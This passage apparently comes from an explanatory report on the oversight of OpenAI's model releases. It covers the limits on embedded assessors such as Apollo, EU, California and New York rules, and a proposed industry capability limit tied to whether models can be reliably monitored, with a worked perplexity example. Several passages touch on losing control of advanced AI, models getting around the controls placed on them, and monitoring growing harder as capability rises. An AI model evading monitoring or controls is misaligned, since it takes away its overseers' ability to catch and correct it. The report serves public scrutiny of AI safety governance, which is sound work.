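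OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

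Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. The assignments are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules and commitments.

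That last omission matters most for a decision to release. An assessor might confirm that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent and never learn that managers had ignored the results, which Slack messages would be likely to reveal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that assessors learn what they have overlooked by talking with employees. But if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

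OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Companies also worry that an assessor could take trade secrets to a competitor. This is a fair reason to control what assessors publish or take away, but a weaker reason to restrict what they read on a company computer that never leaves the building, which was the arrangement in the summer pilot.

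Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach. The firings were ostensibly over information shared in an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz fears they will discourage other staff from speaking openly to assessors.

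More access would not be enough if reviewers lacked the time to use it. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

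### What the law requires

The European Union requires the most before a release. Its AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show compliance by signing the accompanying code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI says that, to comply, it tests each covered model before deployment, writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and does not deploy the model if the risk is too high. It reports the results in a document, which it reviews at least every six months, or sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds.

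European law requires evidence before release, but the company is the first to judge whether that evidence is good enough. OpenAI applies this process to internal deployment only when a model might get around the controls on it. Much of the danger METR described would arise before then.

California relies more on disclosure. Its law requires the larger developers to publish and follow a framework, which must also cover internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. California can thus make a company gather evidence before release to the extent that the company has promised to do so. It is hard to see how a company could violate a sentence saying that it "may consider" pausing. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but those reports come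 after the event.

California also acted against OpenAI only after the alleged incidents had occurred. The attorney general's November suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the return of any improper gains, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An order to change its conduct could cost it far more. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

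New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to govern any release made in 2026.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September, is voluntary. The signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI told ITPro that its four new assessors help it keep that commitment. Such assessments could produce evidence before a release, but nobody can use the Accord to make a company wait for the results.

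### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the industry set common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people could lose control of a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if it shared their intentions. A News reports that under the proposal, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before building a model beyond an agreed limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

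The proposal would require evidence before a model exists, earlier than any of the laws do. It would also address the competition that Anthropic cited for dropping its pledge, since every company would face the same limit. OpenAI would benefit too, because its rivals would face the kind of burden OpenAI says it bore when it paused training in September.

To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of pᵢ at each of N steps, its perplexity is:

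exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower values mean better predictions. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it early in training, before they know what a model will be able to do.

Perplexity is also easy to misread because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the natural logarithms of their token probabilities add up to −200 for both. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their perplexities are e², or 7.4, and e^1.6, or 5.0. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories will find it hard to compare their values and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.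 A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without moving it any closer to a limit based on perplexity alone.

OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time to help establish a common measure, but it calculated the figures on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. It also left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could at least settle how to calculate the figures. Unless a government gave the body legal powers, a company that wanted to exceed a limit could leave it.
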